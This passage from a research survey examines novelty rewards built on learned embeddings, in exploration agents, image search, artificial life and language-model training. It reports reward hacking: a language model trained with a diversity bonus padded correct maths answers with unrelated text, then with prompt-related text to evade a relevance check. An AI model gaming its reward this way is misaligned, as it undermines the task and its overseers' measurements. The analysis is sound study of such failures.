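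Real raters make mistakes, so Ding and colleagues repeated the arm experiment with some answers reversed. Reversing 5% made little difference. Reversing 20% reduced coverage in the final collection from 59.9% to 37.9%, still well above AURORA's.

### Raters, features and images

The third test is closer to the intended use, because nobody has a formula for how different two pictures are. Ding and colleagues searched for varied images that the image generator Stable Diffusion could produce from a single prompt, such as a bear in a national park. They used 10,000 judgements from DreamSim, a model of visual similarity trained on people's answers about 20,000 or so sets of three images, so people's judgements influenced the search only through the model.

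QDHF's images had an average DreamSim distance of 0.517, compared with 0.405 for a baseline that generated 2,000 images at random and kept the 400 that best matched the prompt. DreamSim also supplied QDHF's training signal, so this comparison has the same weakness as judging an image generator by the encoder it learned to match. A blind study with 50 people per prompt is better evidence. Participants found QDHF's images more diverse in 67% of cases and the baseline's more diverse in 25%.

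People do not always prefer more diverse images, though. They preferred QDHF's images in 58% of cases and the baseline's in 32%, but for a prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, more than half preferred the less diverse set. For a cityscape, QDHF produced day and night scenes with little obvious variety within each. Ding and colleagues think that DreamSim, whose ratings guided the search, did not generalize well to different-looking cityscapes, so the search did not reward the variety that DreamSim missed.

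QDHF was also limited by its features. It applied its matrix to CLIP's image embeddings, so human judgements could change how much a difference counted but could not restore one that CLIP had lost. The images in a CLIP-blind pair might therefore stay close together even when the difference was obvious to a rater.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, asked for slightly more information, namely which two of three solutions are most alike and which two are most different. They trained a network on 25,000 such answers about simulated walking robots. A program again supplied the answers, this time by comparing how much each foot touched the ground. The network ranked all three pairs correctly in 31% to 72% of new cases, depending on the robot, compared with 17% to 37% for an autoencoder trained without feedback. Random guessing would be correct in about 17% of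 cases.

A search with the true foot-contact descriptor still achieved a quality-diversity score about 2.5 times as high on average. Learning the raters' distance more accurately did not always help the search. For the HalfCheetah robot, the most accurate network ranked 56% of the pairs correctly but led to a lower score than three less accurate versions of the same method. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples may not predict how a descriptor behaves once a search produces solutions unlike those examples.

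Wang and colleagues list reducing the number of questions and handling disagreement between people as future work. A program that answers from a single true distance cannot test how well a method handles disagreement. One rater may consider two gaits different because the feet move differently, and another because one of them looks clumsy. Averaging their answers produces a distance that matches neither rater's judgement.

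### Exploring with captions

Language also reflects human judgements about which differences matter. People describe two views of the same kitchen in nearly the same words, and they rarely mention exactly where the shadows fall. In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested whether this makes language a good basis for novelty. They suggest, for example, that a person would caption a screen of static as a television with no signal, whatever the pattern, so the static would soon stop counting as novel.

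An agent that measures novelty by comparing captions would find it harder to ignore a television that shows programmes. Captions for a football match, a cooking lesson and a weather report have little in common, so if the agent had a remote control, it could get a new description each time it changed the channel. Captions leave out variety that people don't bother to describe, but they keep the rest, even when it is useless to the agent.

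Tam and colleagues tested agents in two simulated 3D environments. In one, a city of 270 by 270 meters, the agents had no task and were rewarded only for novelty, based on the distance from the current embedding to its nearest stored embeddings. The standard agent used inverse dynamics features. A second agent embedded a caption of each view, which a program wrote from the simulator's internal data. A third used no captions while exploring and embedded the images with networks that had learned to match photographs with captions. The second agent covered up to three times as much of the city as the standard agent, and the third covered about twice as much.

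The captions usually described the object in front of the agent and not its location, so the agent wasn't collecting place names. It presumably covered more ground because it had to move through the city to find new kinds of things to look at, whereas inverse dynamics features can reward small changes of view.

In the other environment, a house full of toys and furniture, the agents had to lift an object, put one on a bed or tray, or find a particular toy. Using image features trained with captions, or embeddings of the captions themselves, improved sample efficiency by 50% to 70% on the first two tasks and by 18% to 38% on the third. The caption program described whether and how the agent was interacting with an object, so picking something up produced a new caption. That would suit the lifting and placing tasks, but the image features did about as well without the caption program, so what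 the program was written to describe can't explain the whole gain.

Training on language, not just on photographs, also seems to matter. Tam and colleagues compared language-trained features with those from a network trained to classify single objects. The classifier's features helped the agent lift and place objects but made it worse at finding a toy among several cluttered rooms.

### Which states share a description

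Tam and colleagues tested whether captions help merely because there are fewer captions than images. They trained an agent whose reward was the error of a network learning to predict the caption from the image. They then replaced the caption program with a fixed function that assigned captions according to visual features from a random network. Each caption remained about as common as before, but it now applied to frames with similar features instead of frames that a person would describe in the same way.

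The agent with the reassigned captions still learned to lift objects faster than an agent with ordinary random network distillation, so coarseness alone helped somewhat. But it failed at placing objects and finding toys, and the agent with the correct captions did better at both. How captions group situations therefore matters, as well as how many groups there are.

Whether the words themselves matter depends on the novelty score. A visit count depends only on which observations share a description, so replacing each distinct sentence with its own arbitrary number would not change it. A score computed by a neural network may change, because a network trained many times on "open the red door" may also give "open the blue door" a somewhat lower novelty score.

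Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, used a score of the second kind in small grid worlds and dungeon tasks. They extended NovelD, which rewards an agent for moving from a familiar state to a more novel one, with a similar bonus for descriptions:

$$r_{lang} = \max\bigl(N(\ell_t) - \alpha\,N(\ell_{t-1}),\; 0\bigr)$$

N(ℓ) is the novelty of the description ℓ as measured by random network distillation, and α is a constant. The agent gets the bonus only the first time a description appears in an episode. They also extended a method in which a second network, the teacher, sets goals for the agent. In their version, the teacher chooses descriptions instead of locations as goals. It earns reward when the agent reaches a goal in no fewer than a minimum number of steps, and this minimum rises as the agent improves.

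Over 13 tasks, the versions with language did 47% to 85% better than the versions without it. Most of the descriptions were irrelevant to the task, and an agent that received a fixed reward for every description failed to learn. The gain therefore came from tracking which descriptions were new or hard to reach. Mu and colleagues also report that, in some settings, their methods did better than versions that ignored the internal structure of the sentences.

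NovelD with language worked best when the agent also kept its ordinary novelty reward, because descriptions alone may be too sparse. If the descriptions of the room mention only whether the drawer is open, the agent gets no more reward from them in an episode once it has seen both, even if it has visited only one corner. The descriptions also don't reward the agent for walking to the drawer before opening it for the first time. An ordinary novelty reward encourages the agent to keep exploring between one description and the next.

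### When a search optimizes against CLIP

The caption-trained networks of Tam and colleagues can also score whole simulated worlds. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, presented ASAL, which searches for simulation rules that keep producing new sights. CLIP embeds pictures of the simulation at successive moments. If all embeddings have length 1, the score for a run of T pictures is essentially

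$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\; \max_{t'<t}\; \phi(x_t)^{\top}\phi(x_{t'})$$

Each term is the similarity between a picture and the most similar earlier one, and lower scores mean a more open-ended simulation. A world that freezes or loops has terms equal to 1. This is a nearest-neighbor novelty score with one neighbor and a memory of the whole run.

CLIP probably places most frames of random static near one another, so a novelty search using CLIP rewards static less than one using raw pixels. But the search also misses differences that CLIP doesn't capture, and it rewards any change that moves CLIP's embedding, whether or not people would call the result new.

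*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on ASAL by adding a model that takes a simulation's output and generates a description of what the simulation should become next. The search then looks for rules that produce images matching that description. This can give a simulation a direction that distance alone does not. But CLIP still measures the match, so the search gets little guidance when the target depends on something CLIP doesn't capture.

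### Models of interestingness

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that any fixed formula for novelty or interestingness will fail in a similar way. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a formula rewards unpredictability, an agent will seek out random noise, such as static. If it rewards learning progress (improvement at a task), an agent can work through endless trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. Each variation is new and learnable, but would soon bore a person.

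OMNI uses a large language model to pick out interesting tasks, given a list of those the agent already does well. The model was trained on a great deal of text by people about what is worth doing, and its selection can change as the list grows. OMNI combines this selection with learning progress to choose what the agent practises next. Agents trained this way did better than agents that practised tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

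This removes one weakness of a fixed embedding, which is that the hundredth variation on a theme counts as new if it is far enough from the other 99. A language model can recognize the theme. OMNI also gives the agent little opportunity to exploit the model's errors, because the agent earns reward for completing a task rather than for making its behavior sound interesting. An agent rewarded directly for the model's rating would have an incentive to find situations that the model overrates, as the image generators did with the encoders they trained on.

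OMNI still depends on the choice of representation. Its model is given a description of the tasks and the agent's abilities, and somebody has to decide what that description includes. The model's output also reflects the interests of the people who wrote its training text, who may have written little about discoveries nobody had made yet or about things that matter to a robot but never to a person.

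Every kind of alignment has a drawback of this sort. An encoder trained on value ignores whatever has not yet affected the reward, a distance learned from raters ignores what they can't see or don't consider important, and captions leave out what people don't mention. The benefit is not guaranteed either. In Freeway, features chosen for predicting value still let the agent collect novelty rewards from traffic. How much information a designer should give up depends on the agent's purpose. A household robot probably loses little by ignoring differences that no person would describe, but a program searching for unfamiliar chemistry or new forms of artificial life might miss what it was built to find.

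A language model's prior knowledge can make up for some of what a description leaves out. Suppose the description lists the furniture in the room but not whether the drawer is open. A novelty score computed on that description would never reward opening the drawer. The model might suggest it anyway, because people often write about drawers with things in them. But unless the list of the agent's abilities mentions drawers, the model has no record of whether the agent has already looked inside, so it may keep making the same suggestion.

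## Novelty rewards in text embeddings for language models

A language model can be the agent that receives a novelty reward. The model answers a prompt, such as a maths problem, and an encoder turns the answer into an embedding. Researchers add novelty rewards because rewarding correctness alone tends to leave a model with fewer ways of answering.

### Why training narrows a model's answers

Many of these methods build on an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then computes an *advantage*:

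$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Correct answers in a group all get the same advantage, but a common method appears in more answers, so training reinforces it more often. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 30%. A softmax converts its scores for these three options into probabilities. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.7. Each training step changes an option's score in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and that average, so A's score rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for every 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 that B's rises. After the softmax, B is slightly less likely than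 before, even though it always gives the right answer.

When every answer in the group is correct, the rewards are equal and GRPO sets all the advantages to zero, so nothing restores B.

In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO to recommend a city to visit, then asked it 100 times. It recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times.

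For problems with a right answer, the usual measure of breadth is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, GRPO raised the pass@k of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for small k but lowered it for large k. The trained model was right more often on a single try, but it could no longer solve some problems that the original model occasionally solved.

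*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* examined which reasoning steps disappear during reinforcement learning. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult maths problems. After the model was trained on worked puzzle solutions, its maths answers averaged 2.0 passages that tried out a hypothesis and 0.41 that abandoned an approach. Reinforcement learning then reduced these to 0.6 and 0.08, while the longest run of setting up, calculating and checking doubled in length. Pass@32 still rose from 23% to 29%, so the model gained more from carrying out its approach thoroughly than it lost by trying fewer approaches.

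A novelty reward is meant to favor answers that use method B over those that use method A, and it does so if the B answers lie far from the others in the embedding space. If the embedding barely depends on which method an answer uses, the reward mostly favors answers that differ in other ways that affect the embedding.

### Rewards from a sentence encoder

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, measure novelty with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small network that turns a text into a single vector. For each prompt, they store the embeddings of the six most recent correct answers. They compare each new answer y with these and with the other correct answers in its group:

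$$r_{int}(y) = \mathbb{1}[y\ \text{correct}]\cdot\Bigl(1-\max_{z}\cos(\phi(y),z)\Bigr)$$

A correct answer scores 0 if its embedding points in the same direction as one of the others, and 1 if it is at right angles to all of them. Wrong answers always score 0. For correct answers, this is a nearest-neighbor score with one neighbor.

The method multiplies the bonus by a weight γ and adds it to the advantage after GRPO has normalized the rewards. This order matters most when all the answers in a group are correct. If the bonus were added before normalization, GRPO would then divide by the spread of the bonuses alone, so a novelty difference of 0.01 could produce the same advantages as a difference of 0.5.

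Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on six sets of maths problems. GRPO alone gave an average pass@1 of 47.1% and pass@16 of 66.4%. Adding the novelty bonus raised these to 51.1% and 70.6%. The full method, which also restarts failed attempts from promising intermediate steps, reached 52.0% and 73.2%.

Much of the gain in pass@16 comes from a few problems. Two of the six sets, AIME24 and AIME25, contain only 30 problems each. The full method gained 20 and 10 points on them by solving nine more problems, which account for 5.0 points of the 6.8-point rise in the average. With a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the average pass@16 rose by 2.6 points.

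Hu and colleagues also prove that their bonus counts newly discovered kinds of correct solution. The proof assumes that two solutions have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. No real sentence encoder comes close to this, because different kinds of solution to a problem still share its names and numbers, and rewording a solution changes its embedding.

Chen and colleagues use the same encoder but reward the group as a whole. Their method, DQO, builds a table L of the similarities between all k answers to a prompt and adds the following term to the reward:

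$$\alpha \log\det(L + I)$$

The determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape that the k embeddings span. If any embedding is a linear combination of the others, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so DQO adds the identity matrix I to L to keep the logarithm finite.

The determinant discourages a group from splitting into a few clusters, which an average distance can reward. Suppose two answers share one embedding and two share another at right angles to the first. Their average distance, measured as 1 minus the cosine, is 0.67. Four different answers with a cosine similarity of 0.4 between every pair average only 0.60. The determinant of L + I is 9 for the two clusters and about 13 for the four different answers.

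The city experiment showed the same pattern. With a reward for average distance, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 recommendations. With a reward for the determinant, the model recommended 11 different cities, although 45 of the recommendations were Budapest.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Chen and colleagues report that DQO raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2%, while pass@1 barely changed, at 76.3% compared with 76.8%. A competing method that encourages less predictable wording, without using an embedding, reached 92.6% on pass@10 and 77.0% on pass@1. But it did much worse at following general instructions, with an average quality of 4.71 compared with 5.92 for DQO. The embedding may therefore help more with open-ended answers than with word problems.

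### The model's own hidden states

A sentence encoder trained on general text may represent mathematical methods poorly. The model that writes the answers may represent them better, so *Representation-Based Exploration* (RepExp) uses its hidden states as the embedding. RepExp averages the final layer's hidden states over all tokens of an answer y, then reduces the dimension of the average with a random projection to get φ(y). It adds the elliptical bonus φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y), multiplied by a weight β, to the reward. The matrix Σ is computed from the embeddings of all the answers in the group, including y.

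DQO uses nearly the same score. To reduce noise in training, it scores each answer by how much the answer changes the group's log-determinant. By a standard determinant identity, this change equals log(1 + b), where b is the answer's elliptical bonus relative to the rest of the group, with λ = 1. RepExp includes the answer itself in Σ, which turns b into b/(1 + b). Both expressions increase with b, so with the same embeddings and λ, the two methods would rank the answers in a group identically. Any difference in which answers they favor therefore comes from the embeddings and λ.

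RepExp had its clearest success on AIME 2024 with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The model trained with RepExp's bonus solved as many problems with 80 answers per problem as the GRPO model did with 256. A rival method uses no embedding and instead rewards correct answers that the model was unlikely to write. It did slightly better than RepExp up to about 64 answers per problem and worse beyond that.

The hidden states change as the model trains. RepExp rebuilds Σ for every batch, so it compares only embeddings from the same version of the model, much as Never Give Up empties its memory after each episode. But RepExp keeps no memory of earlier batches, so an answer can earn the bonus even if the model has written it many times before.

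The researchers also tested the embeddings without any training. They generated thousands of answers to each problem, then used the elliptical bonus to choose which to check first. For most models, this found a correct answer sooner than checking in random order. For the weakest ones, such as a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, it did no better than random order or did worse. One would expect this if weaker models have worse representations.

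It also failed to help when the model sampled answers at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The researchers suspect that this produced less coherent text, which looked novel in the embedding space but was no more likely to be correct.

In other cases, the unusual items are the ones worth finding. When the same selection method was applied to 2,048 computer-generated protein sequences at each length, it needed an average of 6.7 picks to find one that a structure-prediction program rated plausible, compared with 240 for random selection. Whether choosing outliers helps depends on what made them unusual.

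### Surprise under a frozen model

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* scores novelty without comparing embeddings. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and measures how improbable each token of a new answer is under that copy. The score s is the average over the 100 most surprising tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top }100} -\log \pi_{ref}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

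The answers are about 25,000 tokens long, and most of those tokens are predictable, so averaging over the whole answer would hide nearly all the differences between answers. Within a group, the standard deviation was 0.024 for the full average and 0.276 for the top 100.

The method then standardizes s among the correct answers to the same prompt and adds it to the reward:

$$R = R_{base} + 0.1\cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},\,-2,\,2\right)$$

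Wrong answers receive no bonus. Correct answers that are less surprising than average lose some reward, but neither the bonus nor the penalty can exceed 0.2.

On OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 was 29% without the bonus and 36% with it. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the model trained without it did not, and failed on 9 that the other solved. If each of those 25 problems had been equally likely to favor either model, a split at least this favorable to the bonus would happen about 11% of the time, so the result is promising but far from conclusive.

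The bonus brought passages that abandon an approach back to their earlier frequency of 0.41 per answer, and the paper argues that this explains the gain. On the 16 newly solved problems, successful attempts were about eight times as likely as failed ones to hypothesize and backtrack. But only 3 of the 24 successful attempts did, so this pattern cannot fully explain the gain.

This score depends on which text the frozen model assigns low probability to, so unusual wording can raise it as well as unusual reasoning. If ten tokens in the top 100 were each 5 units more surprising, s would rise by 0.5, or nearly two standard deviations. Ten strange words in a 25,000-token answer could therefore bring an average answer close to the maximum bonus. The return of backtracking suggests that the model did more than insert strange words, but it does not show how much of the bonus came from wording.

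The score also measures how improbable an answer is, not how much it differs from the other answers in the group. If the model settled on one unusual method, answers using that method would still be scored as improbable, because the frozen copy's probabilities don't change.

### Correct answers with padding

Chen and colleagues found a clear case of farming when they trained a model on GSM8K with DQO and an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. The model learned to solve the problem correctly and then add random or irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then started a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

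The encoder embeds the whole response, but the outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Text after the answer can therefore change the embedding without affecting the outcome reward.

To see why this pays, suppose the embedding is the average of a vector for the solution and a vector for the padding, scaled to length 1. Four identical solutions followed by four unrelated pieces of padding then have a similarity of 0.5 with each other. Four different solutions without padding might have a similarity of 0.95, since they are all about Gretchen's coins. (The 0.95 is invented for illustration.)

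| Four answers to one problem | Similarity between answers | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| The same solution, no padding | 1 | 1.61 |
| Different solutions, no padding | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| The same solution, unrelated padding | 0.5 | 2.47 |

With these numbers, finding four different methods raises the diversity term by 0.12, while adding four pieces of padding raises it by 0.86. Changing the method moves the embedding, but changing the subject moves it much further. The encoder overweights subject matter, which plays the same role here as the screen in the room with the drawer.

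Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that text on an unrelated subject would earn a smaller reward. The model then wrote padding that was superficially related to the prompt. In one response, it correctly calculated that a man named Bobby spends 5 hours on his lunches and breaks, then wrote and solved a new problem about walking Bobby's dog.

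The check used the same kind of embedding as the reward, so it also measured subject matter instead of relevance to the solution. It also allowed the responses to differ widely, because requiring a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt constrains each embedding in only one of hundreds of directions. If the responses' remaining components are at right angles to one another, the responses' similarity to each other is only 0.8² = 0.64.

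Cutting each response off at its first stated answer before embedding it would remove this kind of padding, but the model could still put irrelevant text before the answer, where it is harder to separate from the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues did not see the padding problem when they replaced the outcome reward with a reward model, a network that scores the quality of a response. The reward model evaluates the entire response, so irrelevant text after a correct answer lowers the quality score, even though it still raises the novelty score computed from the encoder's embeddings.

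This works only while the penalty exceeds the gain in diversity reward. Chen and colleagues gave diversity more weight by replacing I with 0.1I in the determinant, which makes the gap in diversity reward between four identical answers and four completely unrelated ones about five times as large. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but average quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44, even though the reward model was still scoring whole responses.

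Relying on a reward model also limits the method's use, because many reasoning tasks rely on outcome rewards. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and consider outcome rewards inherently vulnerable to this kind of exploitation when combined with another objective.

### What the safeguards prevent

Hu and colleagues argue that rewarding novelty only in correct answers prevents degenerate exploration. This does prevent the model from earning a bonus for varied mistakes, but it would not have excluded the padded GSM8K answers, which were correct. ExTra uses the same sentence encoder with a reward that depends only on correctness, so it seems open to the same exploit, and Hu and colleagues do not report checking for it. Padding does not help a model solve more problems, so the improvement in pass@16 is evidence that the bonus did more than encourage padding, though the model could also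 have padded its answers.

Restricting the bonus to correct answers also removes it on problems where every answer in the group is wrong, which is where exploration is most needed. This is partly why Hu and colleagues restart from intermediate steps. Under RepExp's formula, wrong answers can earn the bonus too, so the model has something to learn from on these problems, but it may learn to make more varied mistakes.

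Limiting the size of the novelty bonus reduces how much correctness or quality is lost in exchange for novelty. A bonus that is too large can be worse than none. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the full ExTra method reached an average pass@16 of 73.2% with γ = 1, compared with 65.2% without the novelty bonus and 60.9% with γ = 5.

But limiting the bonus does little when all the answers are correct, since the bonus is then the only difference between their rewards. Suppose half the answers in a group get a total reward of 1.1 and the other half 0.9. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had been right and half wrong. The frozen-model method applies its limit of 0.2 before the algorithm computes advantages, so this normalization would undo it. Hu and colleagues avoid this by adding their bonus after normalization.

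Freezing the reference keeps the target used to measure novelty from drifting, but it also preserves the frozen copy's faults. The sentence encoder in the padding case was pretrained and frozen, and this did not prevent the exploit.

None of these measures makes the embedding more sensitive to a new method than to a new subject. Addressing the exploit requires an encoder, or some other measure, trained to make that distinction. *Representation-Based Exploration* describes an existing method that trains a classifier to judge whether two responses mean the same thing and uses its output to scale the reward. This resembles learning a distance from people's comparisons. A classifier trained on ordinary answers could still misjudge padded ones, because it would have seen few of them.

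### Tests of whether novelty means new content

A useful novelty measure should score a new method higher than a rewording of an old one. Hu and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing the embedding in ExTra with a count of new four-word sequences, which rewards changes in wording. Average pass@16 was 65.2% with no novelty bonus, 68.2% with the word-sequence count, and 73.2% with the embedding. The embedding therefore seems to capture something useful beyond wording, although rewarding new wording alone produced more than a third of the gain.

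The ExTra paper also measured the diversity of the finished answers. The largest improvement was in a determinant computed from MiniLM embeddings, which rose from 4.29 with GRPO to 4.98 with ExTra. But ExTra used a MiniLM encoder in training, so this measure has the same problem as judging an image generator by the features it learned to match. On a measure of word overlap, where lower means more diverse, the score fell only from 82.8 to 80.6.

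Chen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge which of two models gave more diverse answers, and compared its ratings with people's on 18 prompts. On a scale where scores above 0.5 favor DQO, GPT-4o-mini's average was 0.67 and the people's was 0.66. Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as highly correlated, but the correlation in their published ratings is only about 0.41 across the 18 prompts. GPT-4o-mini and the people both rated DQO as more diverse overall, but they agreed much less on which prompts showed the biggest difference.

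The judge's explanations also mention formatting and phrasing. On Dolly, for example, it credited DQO's answers with more varied formatting, including lists. A judge that counts such differences as diversity can reward changes in presentation, much as an embedding does.

Another common test is to repeat an experiment with a different encoder. Chen and colleagues did this on several tasks and concluded that DQO is robust to the choice. These are the results for GSM8K:

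| Encoder used in training | Distinct four-word sequences | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.39 | 76.5 | 90.9 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.39 | 77.4 | 90.4 |

The result doesn't depend on a quirk of one encoder, but it also doesn't show that any of the three measures the right thing, because they could share the same faults. All three are general-purpose text encoders, and any encoder that places texts on different subjects far apart would reward padding with unrelated text. The diversity score in the table wouldn't reveal this either, since such padding also adds new word sequences.

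Even a very high correlation between encoders is compatible with a large shared error. Suppose one scores several models for diversity with two encoders, and each score is the sum of three independent parts: real diversity with a variance of 1, an error common to both encoders with a variance of 1, and an error specific to each encoder with a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the two encoders is

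$$\frac{1+1}{1+1+0.04} \approx 0.98$$

but the correlation of each with real diversity is only 1/√2.04 ≈ 0.70. Averaging the scores over many answers can push the agreement even higher, because errors specific to one encoder and one answer tend to cancel out, while a shared preference for changes of subject does not.

A more informative test would use pairs of answers whose differences are known. One pair might give the same solution in different words, a second might give different solutions in similar words, and a third might give the same solution with and without padding. If three encoders all assigned the largest distance to the padded pair, their agreement would only show that they share the same fault.

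## How the representation shapes the goals an agent sets itself

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to write about walking Bobby's dog, unprompted, because its reward included a novelty score and changing the subject raised that score. The task limited how far the model could stray, since the answer still had to be correct, but an agent without a task has no such limit.

The claim that an encoder shapes such an agent's goals rests on three premises:

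1. The agent seeks novelty only as the embedding φ measures it.
2. It has time to reach only some of the possible outcomes, so it favors those that score higher.
3. Different encoders rank those outcomes differently.

If all three are true, whoever chooses the encoder partly chooses the agent's goals. A goal here means an outcome that the agent works toward more than the alternatives, whether or not it represents that outcome as a goal.

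The first premise is true of the reward by construction, though training may not produce an agent that pursues the reward well. The third premise is true in general, as the examples of the stretched axes and the nine image encoders showed, but it matters only for outcomes the agent can reach. For example, an encoder that confuses two breeds of dog makes no difference to a robot in a warehouse without dogs.

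The encoder only partly determines what the agent ends up doing. The agent's body, starting point and learning algorithm also affect it, as does the choice of score.

### If the agent had time for everything

In a small world, the encoder mainly affects the order in which an agent reaches outcomes, since with enough time the agent will probably reach them all. If two encoders both distinguish all 200 combinations of position and drawer, agents using either one will probably visit all 200 within a few thousand steps. A designer who only wants every state visited has little reason to prefer one encoder over the other.

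An agent can't try every arrangement of objects in a larger world. If a room has ten objects and each can be in any of 100 cells, there are 10²⁰ arrangements. An agent that tried 1,000 per second would need about 3 billion years to try them all. It will see only a tiny fraction of them, and the encoder influences which ones.

Extra time also doesn't remove a blind spot in the representation, since an agent that discovers something there by accident still earns no novelty reward. And some actions can't be undone, so the order in which the agent acts can determine which outcomes remain possible. For example, an agent that smashes a lamp can't use it later.

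### If the agent also has a task

A task reward can override the encoder's influence only after the agent has found that reward. Until then, nothing the agent has tried has earned any task reward, so the novelty score alone determines where it looks and therefore whether it finds the reward.

Even afterwards, novelty can win for a long time. Suppose fetching a key pays 1 and takes 50 steps, or 0.02 per step, and pressing the screen's button brings up one of 1,000 random patterns. With a count reward, each pattern has appeared about T/1,000 times after T presses, so a press pays about

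$$\sqrt{\frac{1000}{T}}$$

This stays above 0.02 until T reaches 2.5 million. If the two rewards have equal weight, an agent that picks whichever action gives more reward per step will press the button 2.5 million times before it starts fetching keys. With a prediction-error reward, the novelty from a random screen never falls, so the agent does the task only if the task reward has a large enough weight. For example, Martin and colleagues' Freeway agent stood still collecting novelty until they reduced the weight of its bonus.

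Most tasks also leave many choices to the agent. A robot rewarded for bringing a cup can take many routes and handle many other things on the way. If it still receives some novelty reward, the encoder influences those choices even if the robot always brings the cup.

### Choosing targets in a goal space

The agents described so far acquire goals indirectly, because novelty reward makes some actions more likely than others. Other agents set their goals explicitly. Such an agent picks a point g in the embedding space, which is called the *goal space* when used this way, and tries to produce an outcome whose embedding is close to g.

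In an agent that sets its own goals, the encoder determines which targets are possible, which past attempt looks like the best starting point, and whether the new attempt counts as a success. If two outcomes have the same embedding, the agent can't aim for one rather than the other.

An overweighted feature causes a different problem. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate for the screen, from 0 to 10, and one for the drawer, which is 0 when closed and 1 when open. The target is (7, 1), an open drawer with the screen at 7. Memory holds one outcome at (7.2, 0) and another at (5.5, 1). The first is about 1.02 from the target and the second is 1.5 away. The agent therefore starts from an outcome with the drawer closed, even though the target has it open, because the embedding gives the drawer less weight than the screen.

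Picking targets can still amount to seeking novelty. A common method draws each target g uniformly from the smallest box that contains every embedding reached so far. When the embedding space has many dimensions, most of that box is empty. If past outcomes fill a ball in eight dimensions, the box around it has about 63 times the ball's volume, so more than 98% of the targets lie outside anything the agent has reached. Many of these targets may be impossible to reach, but trying to approach them pushes the search outward.

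### Five descriptions of the same artificial life

*Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020) tests how much the goal space affects what such a search finds in Lenia, an artificial-life system that generalizes Conway's Game of Life. Every cell in Lenia's grid holds a continuous value and follows the same local rule. Depending on the rule and the starting pattern, the grid may die out, fill with stripes or spirals, or produce compact shapes that hold together and sometimes move.

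The search could change seven numbers in the update rule and the parameters of a small network that drew the starting pattern. It ran each system for 200 steps on a grid of 256 by 256 cells and recorded only the final image. The first 1,000 of its 5,000 runs used random parameters. For each later run, it picked a target in the goal space, found the stored pattern closest to the target, changed that pattern's parameters at random and ran the system again. It learned only which parameters had produced which images, not a general way of acting as a reinforcement learning agent would.

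The researchers built five fixed goal spaces with eight dimensions each. One described the frequencies in a pattern's texture, and another described the outlines of its shapes. A third used statistics from the original work on Lenia. The last two used features learned by a variational autoencoder (VAE), one from whole patterns and the other from cropped patches.

Diversity was measured by dividing each dimension into 20 intervals and counting the resulting bins that contained at least one pattern. Each search found highly diverse patterns when measured in its own goal space, but did poorly when measured in the other four.

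The texture search is the clearest example. Etcheverry and colleagues meant its goal space to describe textures in general, but the search found only vertical stripes with many different spacings. It could reach new parts of the space just by changing the spacing, without producing spots or spirals. This resembles farming, although the results might have been valuable to someone studying stripes.

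A search tends to score higher for diversity in its own goal space, even if others would see little variety in what it found. Scoring two searches in a third space removes this advantage, but may still favor one of them if the third space resembles its goal space. A claim that a search found diverse patterns is therefore incomplete without stating which embedding was used to measure diversity.

The measure divides each of eight dimensions into 20 intervals, which gives about 26 billion bins, and 5,000 patterns can fill at most 5,000 of them. The score therefore mostly reflects how many patterns differ enough to land in separate bins, not how far apart those bins are.

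### One learned space or many

A learned goal space can still have this problem, even though nobody has to decide in advance what it describes. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a single VAE on the search's own discoveries, updating it after every 100 runs. Its features stopped changing noticeably after two updates, when it had trained on 200 patterns, so it described later patterns in much the same way even though it kept training on them.

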